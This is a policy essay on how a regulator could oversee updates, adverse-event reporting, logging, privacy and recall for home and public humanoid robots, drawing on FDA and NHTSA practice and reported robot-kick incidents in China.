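The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. A maker that departs from its authorised plan may be selling an adulterated and misbranded device under US law, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical software that warns when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, provided it still detects real emergencies about as well as the original did. In one scenario, the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. It performs no worse at its original task, but the maker can't advertise the predictive ability without a new submission because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

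Plans also limit predicate creep, the build-up of small changes through successive 510(k) comparisons. A company that uses the device as a predicate has to compare its product with the version FDA reviewed, not with a later version the maker changed under the plan. The changed version can become a predicate only after it goes through a later 510(k).

Reviewing a plan takes expertise, because FDA has to judge tests for versions of a device that don't exist yet. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A robot regulator with too few specialists could easily approve a plan without realising how much freedom it gave the maker.

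### A draft plan for a home robot

Suppose a regulator has authorised a humanoid to tidy kitchens and carry household objects, but not to lift people. The table outlines a plan that would let the maker improve the robot's grip.

| Part of the plan | Draft for the home robot |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the model to grasp 200 listed objects more reliably, with no new tasks or users and the same limits on force and speed |
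| Frequency and delivery | At most one update a month, the same for every robot, installed only while the robot is docked |
| Data | Recordings from homes where everyone recorded has agreed; an outside laboratory keeps the test objects and rooms secret |
| Pass mark | Fewer drops than the previous version, no serious hazard above the limit set for version 1, and 3,000 lifts of a heated pan without a drop |
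| Tests of the whole robot | Repeat the collision, fall and emergency-stop tests, and check that the robot still refuses forbidden tasks |
| Release | Update 1 percent of robots first, and restore the old version if serious faults appear |
| Impact assessment | Explain how a firmer grip could pinch a finger, how a heavier load could affect balance, and how several updates could interact |

At two minutes a lift, ten robots could finish the pan test in ten hours, so it wouldn't hold up a monthly update much.

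Under this plan, the maker wouldn't need a new review to release a version that drops fewer mugs. A version that lifts people would need a new review with its own trial, even if it passed every test in the table, because none of those tests measures how the robot holds a frail person or what happens if its battery fails halfway through a lift. If engineers found that retraining on heavy saucepans had accidentally taught the robot to lift an adult, the maker would have to keep that ability locked until the regulator had reviewed it. Faster arm movements would also fall outside the plan, because they would increase the force of a collision.

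Some updates would be harder to classify. A maker might describe both a new mug and a new kitchen knife as "small objects", but only the mug is much like the objects already listed. Listing objects individually makes the plan less convenient but makes a breach much easier to prove.

The hardest part would be ensuring that training on mugs changes only how the robot handles mugs. In a vision-language-action model, the same network may interpret the request, recognise a child and move the robot's hand, so retraining could affect all three. The maker would therefore have to repeat most of the original safety tests for each release, although the plan would save it from waiting for a regulator's decision.

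Repeated attempts could also let a version pass by luck. A version that drops the pan once in 1,000 lifts on average has about a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 lifts without a drop. If the maker tried 20 such versions, the chance that at least one would pass is about 64 percent. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the maker to report the failures as well as the version that passed.

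### When another company updates the model

A robot maker may not control the model. If the maker rents it from a supplier that runs it in the cloud, the supplier could change the robot's behaviour overnight without changing anything on the robot.

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, FDA asked how device makers should detect and assess changes to another company's model. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering options that range from recording the change in the maker's quality system to obtaining FDA authorisation before it takes effect. FDA also asked about contracts and technical controls that would help makers respond to supplier updates.

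Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, advises device makers to negotiate for a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. The person who wrote this advice had earlier proposed running a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes. Nightly testing might be adequate for software that drafts reports for a doctor to check, but a robot could burn someone after a change and before the next test. A robot regulator should require the maker to show that it can refuse an update and keep using the version it tested. Keeping a copy of the model on the robot would make this easier.

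The maker also needs to know what it is accepting. FDA's paper suggests a voluntary master file. The model's developer would give the agency confidential information, which device makers could cite in their own submissions without seeing it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, safety guardrails and commitments about updates. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to show that its finished product was safe and effective.

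Such a file would be useful for robots because several makers may build on the same model. If the supplier discovered that its model sometimes mistook a crawling child for a pet, the regulator could use the file to identify the affected robots. But FDA's paper acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose", as quoted by Innolitics, and a small robot maker would have little power to make them do so. The regulator could give suppliers a stronger incentive by refusing to authorise robots whose model had no file.

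### Robots that learn in the home

A robot can also change without an update. If robots learn from their owners, two that left the factory with the same model may behave differently a month later. One household might teach its robot to hand over knives handle first, and another might accidentally teach its robot to ignore a child saying "stop".

Medical devices offer little experience with algorithms that keep changing after sale. When FDA published its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change over time. The guidance does allow makers to propose automatic changes and changes that differ between devices. FDA suggests setting limits on what the software may alter, and asks makers to explain which local conditions would justify a difference between devices.

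For a home robot, the safest boundary would probably be between remembering facts and learning skills. The robot could store a map of the home, the owner's name for each room and the place where the plates go without changing its model. A mistaken memory could still cause harm, for instance if the robot recorded bleach as washing-up liquid, but an engineer could find and correct the entry. A change spread across millions of numbers in a neural network is much harder to inspect.

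If the maker wants the model to keep learning after sale, safety data from other robots become less informative. For a single robot that spends two hours a day near people, a year without a serious injury rules out only rates above about one per 243 hours. The regulator would need evidence about the learning process as well as the robot as it leaves the factory.

One way to check whether robots stay safe as they learn from their users would be to place identical robots with 50 different testers for several months. Some testers would teach carefully, while others would give contradictory instructions or reward dangerous shortcuts. An independent laboratory would then repeat the original safety tests on every robot. Even if all 50 passed, as many as 6 percent of robots taught by similar people could still learn behavior that fails the tests. Lowering that limit to below 1 percent would require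 about 300 robots, all of which would have to pass. The maker would also have to repeat the trial whenever it changed how the robots learn.

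## Reading adverse-event reports and their gaps

Tests before sale will miss some dangers, especially in a robot that keeps changing, so a regulator also needs to hear about harm afterwards. For medical devices, FDA relies heavily on adverse-event reports, which cover malfunctions and deaths or injuries that a device may have caused. It publishes redacted versions in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database.

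### How an injury becomes a report

If the brakes on a powered wheelchair fail in a nursing home and the user breaks a hip, the home must report the injury to the maker within 10 working days. If the user dies, the home must also tell FDA. The maker then has 30 days from learning of the event to report it to FDA, or five working days for certain high-risk events, according to RAPS. Makers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

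If the same accident happened in the user's house, the user and family could report it but wouldn't have to. The maker's duty to report begins only when it learns of the accident. In most accidents with home humanoids, no hospital or nursing home would be required to report.

An adverse-event report combines codes with free text, as FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains. The codes describe what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient. In the free text, the reporter describes the event, and the manufacturer can add its own account. Other fields cover the model and lot number, where the event happened, and whether the manufacturer examined the device.

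Some of the answers that FDA's *MDR Data Files* lists for adverse-event reports would suit robots well. The location can be a home, a playground or a street, and the operator can be recorded as "device unattended". But there is no separate field for the software version or for how many hours the device had operated.

FDA officials told GAO that they receive and review 2 to 4 million reports a year, or roughly 8,000 to 16,000 every working day. Reviewers sometimes find an important pattern. In 2022, they evaluated reports that a silicone breathing tube could block a patient's airway, and FDA warned healthcare providers. The maker issued a safety notice two days later, and FDA classified the recall as Class I. But FDA identified the problem in only 145 of the 3,934 recalls that GAO counted, and it found some of those problems through factory inspections.

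The number of device records in FDA's files grew from 53,114 for 2000 to about 2.9 million for 2025. This increase doesn't measure how much more dangerous devices became, because more of them are in use and reporting practices have changed. One accident can also produce several records, because FDA keeps a separate one for each source. If a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and the patient all report the same fall, the files contain four records of it.

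### The new database

On 11 March 2026, FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database for everything it regulates, and said that MAUDE would move into it in May. The move seems to have run late. In late July, the MAUDE search page was still running, and FDA's page of data files still described the transfer as upcoming.

In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects the new system, AEMS, to cover device reports back to 1986 and let users sort and graph them. MAUDE shows only the last ten years. AEMS should therefore make reports easier to find, but because companies' reporting duties stay the same, it won't add reports that nobody files.

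### What the reports showed about surgical robots

Surgical robots are the best-studied robots in these records. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed reports from 2000 to 2013. They wrote software to process the text, then sorted the events by type of malfunction, effect on the patient and surgical specialty. Software makes it practical to analyse thousands of narratives, but it can misclassify them. FDA warns, for instance, that a report may contain the word "death" even when the reporter doesn't think the device caused or contributed to a death.

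According to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, the analysis covered 10,624 reports, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of device malfunctions. Surgeons performed an estimated 1.75 million robotic operations over the same years. From 2007 onwards, the reported rate of deaths and injuries was fairly stable, averaging 83.4 per 100,000 operations (95 percent confidence interval 74.2 to 92.7), or about one in 1,200.

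A stable rate could mean that the robots were not getting safer, or that they were getting safer while hospitals became more willing to report.

Heart, chest, head and neck operations had a rate of 232.9 per 100,000, 2.2 times the rate of 106.3 for gynaecology and urology. Both rates are above 83.4 because they also count operations in which the surgeon had to switch to another technique. The difference between the specialties doesn't necessarily come from the robot, since heart surgery is dangerous even without one and surgeons in the higher-rate fields had used robots less.

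The most common specific fault was a burnt or broken piece of an instrument falling into the patient, in 14.7 percent of reports. Electrical arcing accounted for 10.5 percent, instruments that activated unintentionally for 8.6 percent, and system or software errors for 5.0 percent. An autonomous humanoid would probably have a different mix of faults, since da Vinci's software doesn't choose what to do. It would also lack da Vinci's main fallback, a surgeon who can finish the operation without the robot, as happened in 7.3 percent of the events. If a humanoid fails while helping an elderly person out of the bath, there may be nobody else to take over.

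Newer analyses cover narrower groups of reports. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 reports about robotic hip replacements from 2017 to 2021, describing 546 separate events. Hardware failure during the operation accounted for 304 of them. Gynaecology reports from 2010 to 2020, which the 2026 review also covers, mostly concerned instruments and other accessories.

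### Why report counts can't rank robotic and ordinary surgery

Suppose a hospital does 1,000 robotic operations and 1,000 ordinary ones, and ten patients in each group suffer a serious accidental cut. After the robotic operations, staff suspect the machine in six cases and report them. After the ordinary operations, they attribute nine cases to the surgeon and report only the one in which the scissors broke. MAUDE would then hold six reports about robotic surgery and one about ordinary surgery, although the risk was identical.

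Bias could also make the robot look safer than it was, if surgeons chose healthier patients for it. FDA says not to use these reports to compare event rates between devices or over time. A fair comparison would need records of every operation of both kinds, with all complications counted the same way, and preferably patients assigned at random.

Home robots will raise the same difficulty. If a humanoid spills a hot pan and scalds a child, the accident will probably make the news, but product databases won't record the same accident when a parent causes it.

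### Missing exposure

No one can calculate a rate from Graefe and colleagues' 521 reports, or from the reports about the TruDi navigation system, without knowing the number of operations. Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna (2021) had the same problem in *Robotic stapler use*, which examines the staplers that surgical robots use to close tissue. They attributed 31 complications of at least moderate severity since 2014 to the staplers, but concluded that calculating a complication rate would require data on how often surgeons used them.

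Alemzadeh and colleagues could estimate an adverse-event rate because operations are easy to count. Nobody yet counts the hours that home robots spend near people, so we cannot calculate a similar rate for them.

### Harm that nobody reports

Many adverse events are never reported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of healthcare workers and estimated that about 45 percent had encountered an adverse event with a device, but only 17 percent had ever reported one. Fewer than two in five of those who had encountered an event had ever reported one, assuming that everyone who filed a report had also encountered an event. This calculation is rough because the two estimates come from partly different surveys, whose results varied widely. The share of events that get reported could be even lower, because a nurse who saw ten events and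 reported one counts as someone who reports.

Manufacturers sometimes fail to report too. In 2023, an FDA investigator visited the maker of a warming blanket for patients with hypothermia and found that some blankets had overheated and burned people's skin. GAO says the company had not reported the burns and had no proper procedure for doing so. Anyone who had searched MAUDE for burns from that blanket would have missed them and might have concluded that there were none.

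### Reports that arrive months late

A study in *The BMJ*, led by Alexander Everhart of Washington University, examined 4,432,548 reports that FDA received from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. The team compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of an event with the date FDA received the report. Only 71 percent of the reports clearly arrived within 30 days.

The study described in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* showed that about 600,000 adverse-event reports reached FDA after the deadline. This is 16 percent of the reports with usable dates. Two thirds of the late reports were more than six months old when FDA got them, and the late reports included 1,004 deaths. BMJ Group puts the number that missed the deadline at over 1.2 million, which is too strong because that total includes 685,094 reports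 with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time.

Late reporting was more common for the riskiest devices. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4 percent of those about Class III devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent for Class I. More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and 13 devices, so a regulator could have substantially reduced late reporting by pursuing a few companies.

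Becton Dickinson, one of the companies involved, replied that its reports were not delayed customer complaints. It said it had found the events while reviewing 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). The company may not have held complaints back, but the evidence had been in its files since as early as 2018 without anyone treating it as a safety report. Robot makers will have far more data of this kind because their machines record what they do.

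Reporting delays would be especially damaging for a robot with monthly software updates, because a report that arrived six months late would concern software the maker had since replaced about six times.

### The Philips breathing machines

Philips sold machines that push air through a mask to keep a sleeping person's airway open. In 2021, it began recalling millions of them because the foam that muffled their noise could break down, and users could then inhale particles or fumes. Philips had received complaints about the foam for years before the recall, but it reported many of them to FDA only after the recall began.

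The owner of one machine had little chance of recognising the problem, because black specks in a tube could look like dirt and a cough has many causes. Philips had a much better chance because it could compare complaints from many customers. The reporting system depends on the maker passing on such complaints, even though this may lead to an expensive recall.

GAO notes that FDA received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the machine between 2021 and 2024, when the product left the market. These reports don't establish how many people the foam killed, because many users were already ill and a widely publicised recall makes relatives more likely to suspect the machine. But if FDA had received the earlier complaints on time, it could have investigated before publicity affected who came forward.

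### Summary reports kept out of public view

From 1997 to 2019, FDA let some device makers send summaries of many events instead of individual reports. These summaries did not appear in MAUDE, the public database. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that makers had reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017. A surgeon who looked up a device in MAUDE could therefore have seen only a small part of its record.

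FDA defended the programme as a more efficient way to review events. That is a reasonable argument for minor, well-understood faults, since a reviewer learns very little from reading 10,000 nearly identical reports. It doesn't explain why the public couldn't see the totals. FDA ended the programme in June 2019 and released the old files. Citeline's *Makers Of An Array Of Devices Can Now Report Malfunctions In Summaries* describes a separate scheme that lets makers of many devices summarise malfunctions every quarter.

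Summary reporting also continued under exemptions that FDA never made public, according to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026), which covers a *BMJ* study published in November 2026. Of the summary reports in the study, 57 percent described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. Eleven percent wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 other events.

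### When the maker judges the cause

More than 95 percent of the reports in FDA's MAUDE database come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, so the company that made a device usually writes the official account of whether the device was at fault. FDA classifies a report as a death only if the reporter believes that the device caused or may have contributed to the death. A manufacturer that attributes a death to the patient's illness can therefore leave it out of that category without necessarily being dishonest.

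Often the manufacturer hasn't examined the device either. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that manufacturers had evaluated the device in only 37 percent of the 5.1 million events reported from 2015 to 2019. Sometimes they can't, because a hospital has thrown the device away or it is still inside the patient. This reliance on manufacturers is one of the main objections in CEPR's *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, which argues that the system severely undercounts harm.

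The maker of a humanoid robot would have even more control over the evidence, since it would probably hold the camera recordings and understand the model better than anyone else. An injured visitor who remembered the robot lunging might have no way to check the maker's claim that the visitor had walked into it.

### Wrong outputs that leave no malfunction

FDA had cleared 691 AI-enabled devices by July 2023, but a search of MAUDE in November 2024 found reports about only 36 of them. Those reports covered 489 events: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The reports were somewhat informative, since 14 of the 36 devices had also been recalled, compared with 26 of the other 655. However, some of the reports may have been filed after the recall, too late to give early warning of it.

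*Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found even fewer reports about software-only products. There were 215 from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000 reports in the database. Such software may be safer than an infusion pump because it can't leak or catch fire, but its mistakes are also much harder to notice.

Software designed to detect 95 percent of strokes on brain scans will miss 50 among 1,000 stroke patients while working as specified. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the detection rate falls to 90 percent, the software will miss 100. The extra 50 misses look the same as the expected ones. No error message appears, the doctor may miss the same strokes, and the family will probably attribute the harm to the disease. US rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and nobody can identify that failure from a single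 scan.

MAUDE already has a suitable problem code for a wrong answer, but somebody has to discover the error before reporting it. The code, for incorrect, inadequate or imprecise results, was the most common in FDA's counts for June to October 2026, with 250,506 uses. Many of these probably involve products such as glucose monitors, whose users can check a reading against a second test. StarFish Medical, a device design company, is therefore only partly right to argue that MAUDE has no mechanism for reporting failures specific to AI, such as concept drift, in which a model gets worse because the world no longer resembles its training data.

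Premarket evidence rarely fills this gap. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three devices with studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

Some robot errors will be easier to see because they leave a broken plate or a bruise. Others will be as hard to see as the missed strokes. If a robot puts an elderly man's tablets in the wrong compartment and he collapses two days later, its motors, cameras and software may all have worked normally.

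### What a robot regulator should copy

Robot makers, like device makers, should have to report dangerous malfunctions even when nobody is hurt. A robot that drops a pan of boiling water in an empty kitchen shows the same fault as one that drops it beside a child. The regulator should also let anyone file a report, and publish the narratives for researchers to download. Under FDA's rules, a report isn't an admission that the device caused the harm. A similar rule would give robot makers less reason to delay reporting an accident while they consult lawyers.

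Makers should have to report any robot action that caused serious harm or easily could have, whether or not the robot malfunctioned. A robot that hands a toddler a bottle of bleach may have met its specifications, recognising, gripping and carrying the bottle perfectly.

A robot regulator should also refuse to grant private exemptions. If it accepts summaries of minor faults, each should be public and include the number of events and the software versions involved. The electronic form could reject reports with impossible dates. This would be a simple way to avoid the gap that affected almost one in six reports in the *BMJ* study.

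Finally, after a serious injury, the maker should have to preserve the recordings and give them to an independent investigator, so that its own opinion about the cause is not the only one on file. The maker should still investigate, because it knows the machine best.

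## Setting up surveillance and recall for robots in use

In 2026, Chinese media reported two cases in which a humanoid robot kicked a child. The earlier one happened on 12 November 2025 in Xiangyang, where a kindergarten class had gone to a science museum to watch a robot. According to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), the robot took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun, and its foot hit a five-year-old girl in the mouth. She lost four milk teeth and needed stitches. The museum said the operator, who worked for the contractor running its exhibits, had misjudged the safe distance during a rehearsal.

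In the second case, a robot doing martial-arts moves kicked a boy in the abdomen at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, on 1 June 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* says that the robot was probably a Unitree G1 and that the cause is still unknown. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) says that the boy had no serious injury but that his mother thought staff were slow to respond.

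Both robots were kicking as part of a show, and a person was operating at least the one in Xiangyang. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what a learned model would do in a kitchen, but better evidence of how slowly information about injuries travels. Editors at the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, built their Xinjiang entry from five press articles. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a similar monitor that uses software to summarise news stories. Its Xiangyang entry, *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*, is dated 29 August 2026, more than nine months after the kick and only days after the press reported the family's dispute over compensation.

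More such injuries are likely. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) cites a forecast that China's robot rental market will grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. A park manager told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can put on shows, and that operators don't know what counts as compliance because the industry has no common standard. Experts the magazine consulted want accident reporting for robots in public places.

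### Which events to report

A reporting rule should define events so that two people with the same facts would classify them the same way. In December 2025, a Unitree G1 kicked an engineer during a test. The automated notes in the OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) classify the kick as an "incident" for one article and as a "hazard" for another. A company with the same choice would have good reason to pick the milder label.

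The rule should also cover loss of balance, even if the robot touches nobody. Early in 2026, a G1 fell over in front of a crowd, then thrashed its limbs and hit a man in the nose, according to Futurism. If he had been standing a metre further away, a rule limited to injuries would not have covered the fault. In a 2025 test, a Unitree H1 moved so violently that it knocked over the computer controlling it and stopped only after a complete power shutdown. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes the movements to badly tuned software that was trying to rebalance the robot.

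Ingold proposes that robot makers report physical injuries, near misses, privacy violations, cybersecurity incidents and "unexpected autonomous behaviors". The last category is too vague, because it would include a robot taking an unusual route around a sofa. Criteria based on physical facts are better, and a regulator could start with the following list.

| Event | Example | First report due |
|---|---|---|
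| Death or hospital treatment | A kick that knocks out a child's teeth | 24 hours |
| Hostile takeover | A stranger gains control of the arms or cameras | 72 hours |
| Lesser injury or failed stop | A bruised nose, or a robot that keeps moving after someone presses the stop button | 5 days |
| Near miss | A fall within two metres of a person, or a movement that ended only when someone cut the power | Monthly count |

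Tilt and joint sensors can record most falls automatically, so nobody would need to write up each one. The monthly count would leave out near misses that the sensors don't detect, such as a robot offering bleach to a toddler whose father takes it away. It would help to give owners an easy way to report these, perhaps by telling the robot.

### Who reports, and how fast

In Xiangyang, the museum, its contractor, the kindergarten and the robot's maker could each have assumed that reporting was someone else's job. A robot law should therefore require the maker and any business that operates or rents out the robot to report accidents. Families could report them voluntarily.

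US law has two possible models for this duty. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to report dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has a standing order on reporting crashes of automated vehicles. The table compares the two, using the 2025 version of NHTSA's order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*.

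| | Consumer product defects | Automated vehicle crashes |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that the product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | A crash that meets listed criteria, even if someone has only alleged it |
| Who must report | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers | Manufacturers and operators that the order names |
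| Deadline | 24 hours after getting that information, with normally up to 10 working days to investigate first | Five calendar days for serious crashes; the 15th of the next month for others |
| Publication | Usually confidential unless the agency acts or the company agrees | Monthly, with some details removed |

The consumer rule has the shorter deadline, but it may start to run much later because the company first has to decide what its information means. After the Xiangyang kick, a maker could have concluded that the operator was at fault and the robot had no defect. That argument is harder to make under the crash order, because a company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it receives information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has checked the facts. Robots need a rule like the crash order, with the consumer rule's 24-hour deadline for the worst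 injuries.

Ingold gives two other precedents for fast reporting. Employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within 8 hours, and a critical infrastructure law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting significant cyber incidents. Ingold also points out that it is unclear which US agency should receive reports about robots. The CPSC would be a natural choice for home robots. It named a chief AI officer in October 2026, but the latest announcements in CPSC's *Newsroom Press Releases* include no rule on robots. A single reporting website could pass each report to the right agency, so a museum wouldn't have to work out whether its robot was a consumer product or workplace equipment.

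### What the crash order requires, and its flaws

The current order, which NHTSA issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It covers fully automated driving and "Level 2" assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver keeps watch. A crash falls under the order only if the system was on during the crash or at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

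A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving, the same deadline applies if a vehicle has to be towed away. Companies report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They also report crashes that cause less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A company that doesn't report properly can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

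NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists many of the weaknesses in the agency's crash data. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. A company whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes than a competitor that hears about them only when customers complain. Some crashes appear more than once. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential three of the most useful items for working out what went wrong: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash.

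Several commenters in 2026 wanted NHTSA's order to cover near misses, total mileage or independent checks. NHTSA declined all three in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), but said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation. It argued that near-miss reports would add to companies' work and that checking reports first would delay them. It described the order as an early-warning system, not a way to compare companies, and said it could request mileage during an investigation.

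That defence is reasonable for cars. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, which gives it plenty of crashes to investigate. A robot regulator would have far fewer injuries to learn from, at least at first, so it would need data on near misses and hours of use to notice a change. The extra work would also be smaller than for cars. NHTSA estimates that preparing each crash report takes a company about two hours, whereas a connected robot can count its own falls and working hours.

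### Identifying the robot and its software

China has begun to give humanoid robots individual identity codes. According to NewsX, each code has 29 digits: two for the country, four for the company, six for the product model and 17 for the serial number. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that more than 28,000 robots of 200 models already have one, and that the associated platform logs joint wear, battery status and AI training history.

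Guangming Daily (2026) reports that people who meet a robot on the street can scan its "ID card" with a phone to see its maker, model and production date, but this may be premature, since the Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes the cards as a future feature. A visible code would help after an accident, because an injured visitor may have no other way to identify the robot's maker.

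The code identifies the robot's body but not its software. If version 12 of a model grips too hard and version 13 doesn't, two robots with neighbouring serial numbers could pose different risks. Each injury report should also give the versions of the learned model and the separate safety software and state whether a person was steering. The crash order lets companies keep software versions confidential, but the robot regulator should publish them so that researchers can see whether reports cluster around one update.

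### Counting robot-hours

Reported incidents can rise because robots are used more or because a software update is faulty. To tell the difference, the regulator needs to know how much the robots are used, so makers should report usage every month for each software version.

The simplest measure is the number of hours the robot spent moving. Hours spent moving within two metres of a person would be more informative, because a robot that vacuums an empty flat all day has little chance to hurt anyone. But the robot would have to detect people to count those hours. If its cameras often missed crawling children, the count would leave out some of the most dangerous time, and nobody could tell from the maker's figures. A regulator should collect both totals and check the second against observations from a few volunteer homes.

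Makers should also divide the hours by broad type of task, such as carrying hot food or helping someone stand. Otherwise a robot could seem to become more dangerous because more owners started using it for riskier jobs.

### Getting hold of the logs

The Xiangyang girl's family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications, the training records, the robot's operating log and any investigation report. By late August 2026, they had received none of these, according to 紫牛新闻. The family had seen the museum's surveillance video, which shows the robot's foot moving but not which command the operator sent.

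The log matters because the same video can fit several explanations. In Xinjiang, the operator may have started the kick too close to the children, the robot may have drifted out of position, or the boy may have stepped forward. A useful log would record the commands, the software versions, the position and force of each joint, what the robot's cameras detected and whether a person or the model was in control. Humanoid.guide's *Hubei Innovation Center launches humanoid robot ID numbers pilot* describes a Chinese scheme that ties operating logs and maintenance records to a robot's identity code, partly to settle who is liable.

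The robot should automatically lock the relevant part of its log after a hard impact, a fall or an emergency stop. The crash order's 30-second window would be too short for some household accidents. A robot might leave a pan handle over the edge of the hob, and a child might pull it down ten minutes later. Owners should be able to lock the log by hand in such cases. The injured person should also get a copy, even if they don't own the robot.

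### Privacy in the home

Continuous recording would make investigations easier but would give the maker footage from inside every home with a robot. US privacy law already restricts some of this recording. Ingold notes that Illinois requires written consent before a company collects biometric identifiers, such as face scans, with damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Federal rules require a parent's verifiable consent before a company passively collects data from a child under 13. A robot can't easily get consent from visitors, such as a plumber or a child's friend, before its cameras record them.

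Most surveillance doesn't need video. The maker can calculate rates from hours, falls, impacts and software versions, none of which has to include a face or a voice. The robot could store footage on board and record over it after about an hour, unless an accident locked it. After a serious injury, an independent investigator could view the locked footage and blur anyone who wasn't involved. In a bathroom, a robot could save joint forces and a rough outline of the person's position instead of pictures.

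Owners shouldn't be able to delete a locked recording after a serious injury, because it might show that they had told the robot to do something dangerous. Keeping the recording intrudes on privacy, so the law should set a date for deletion and ban the use of the footage for training or advertising. The regulator should also protect privacy in the reports it publishes. In its published crash reports, NHTSA removes the last six characters of the vehicle identification number and gives only the month of the crash. A similar report of a robot accident in a small town could still identify the family, so the regulator might have to leave out the location as well.

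### Would anyone notice a dangerous update?

Suppose 10,000 robots each run for four hours a day and injure someone once per million hours. In six months they run for 7.3 million hours, so the regulator should expect 7.3 injuries. If the maker then sends every robot an update that doubles the injury rate, the regulator should expect 14.6 over the next six months.

The regulator can't raise the alarm whenever the count passes 7.3, because with no change in the robots it would still reach nine or more about 31 percent of the time. If injuries happen independently, the chance of exactly k of them when the expected number is λ is:

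P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

These chances add up to about a 4 percent probability of 13 or more injuries if the robots don't change, and about 70 percent after the update. An alarm set at 13 injuries would therefore rarely go off by accident, but it would miss the doubling about three times in ten, even with every injury reported.

Many injuries will go unreported, as the medical device reports suggest. The table compares full reporting with two other situations. In the last row, the robots record ten near misses for every injury, and the update doubles both.

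| What the regulator receives | Expected before and after | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every injury, for six months | 7.3 and 14.6 | 13 | 4% | 70% |
| One injury in ten, for six months | 0.73 and 1.46 | 3 | 4% | 18% |
| Every near miss, for one month | 12.2 and 24.3 | 19 | 4% | 88% |

Better statistical methods can't make up for missing reports. If the regulator received only a tenth of them, it could lower the alarm threshold to two reports. It would then catch the change about 43 percent of the time, but it would also raise a false alarm about 17 percent of the time.

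Automatic near-miss counts do much better, and they produce results in one month instead of six, which suits monthly software updates. Checking monthly does raise the chance of a false alarm, to about 23 percent over six months. The near misses counted must also be of a kind that leads to injuries. An update that made the robot steadier but worse at recognising hot pans could reduce falls while more people got burned.

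A news story could also double the count by persuading people to report two injuries in ten instead of one. The maker could reduce this problem by giving the update to a random half of the robots at first, because the news would affect reports about both halves. In the example above, there would be about 37 near misses in six months among the robots without the update and 73 among those with it.

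A small first release is useful mainly for catching frequent faults. One percent of the fleet is 100 robots, which would log about 12,000 hours in a month. Even at the doubled rate, the chance of any injury in that time would be about 2 percent.

### What recall powers are worth in practice

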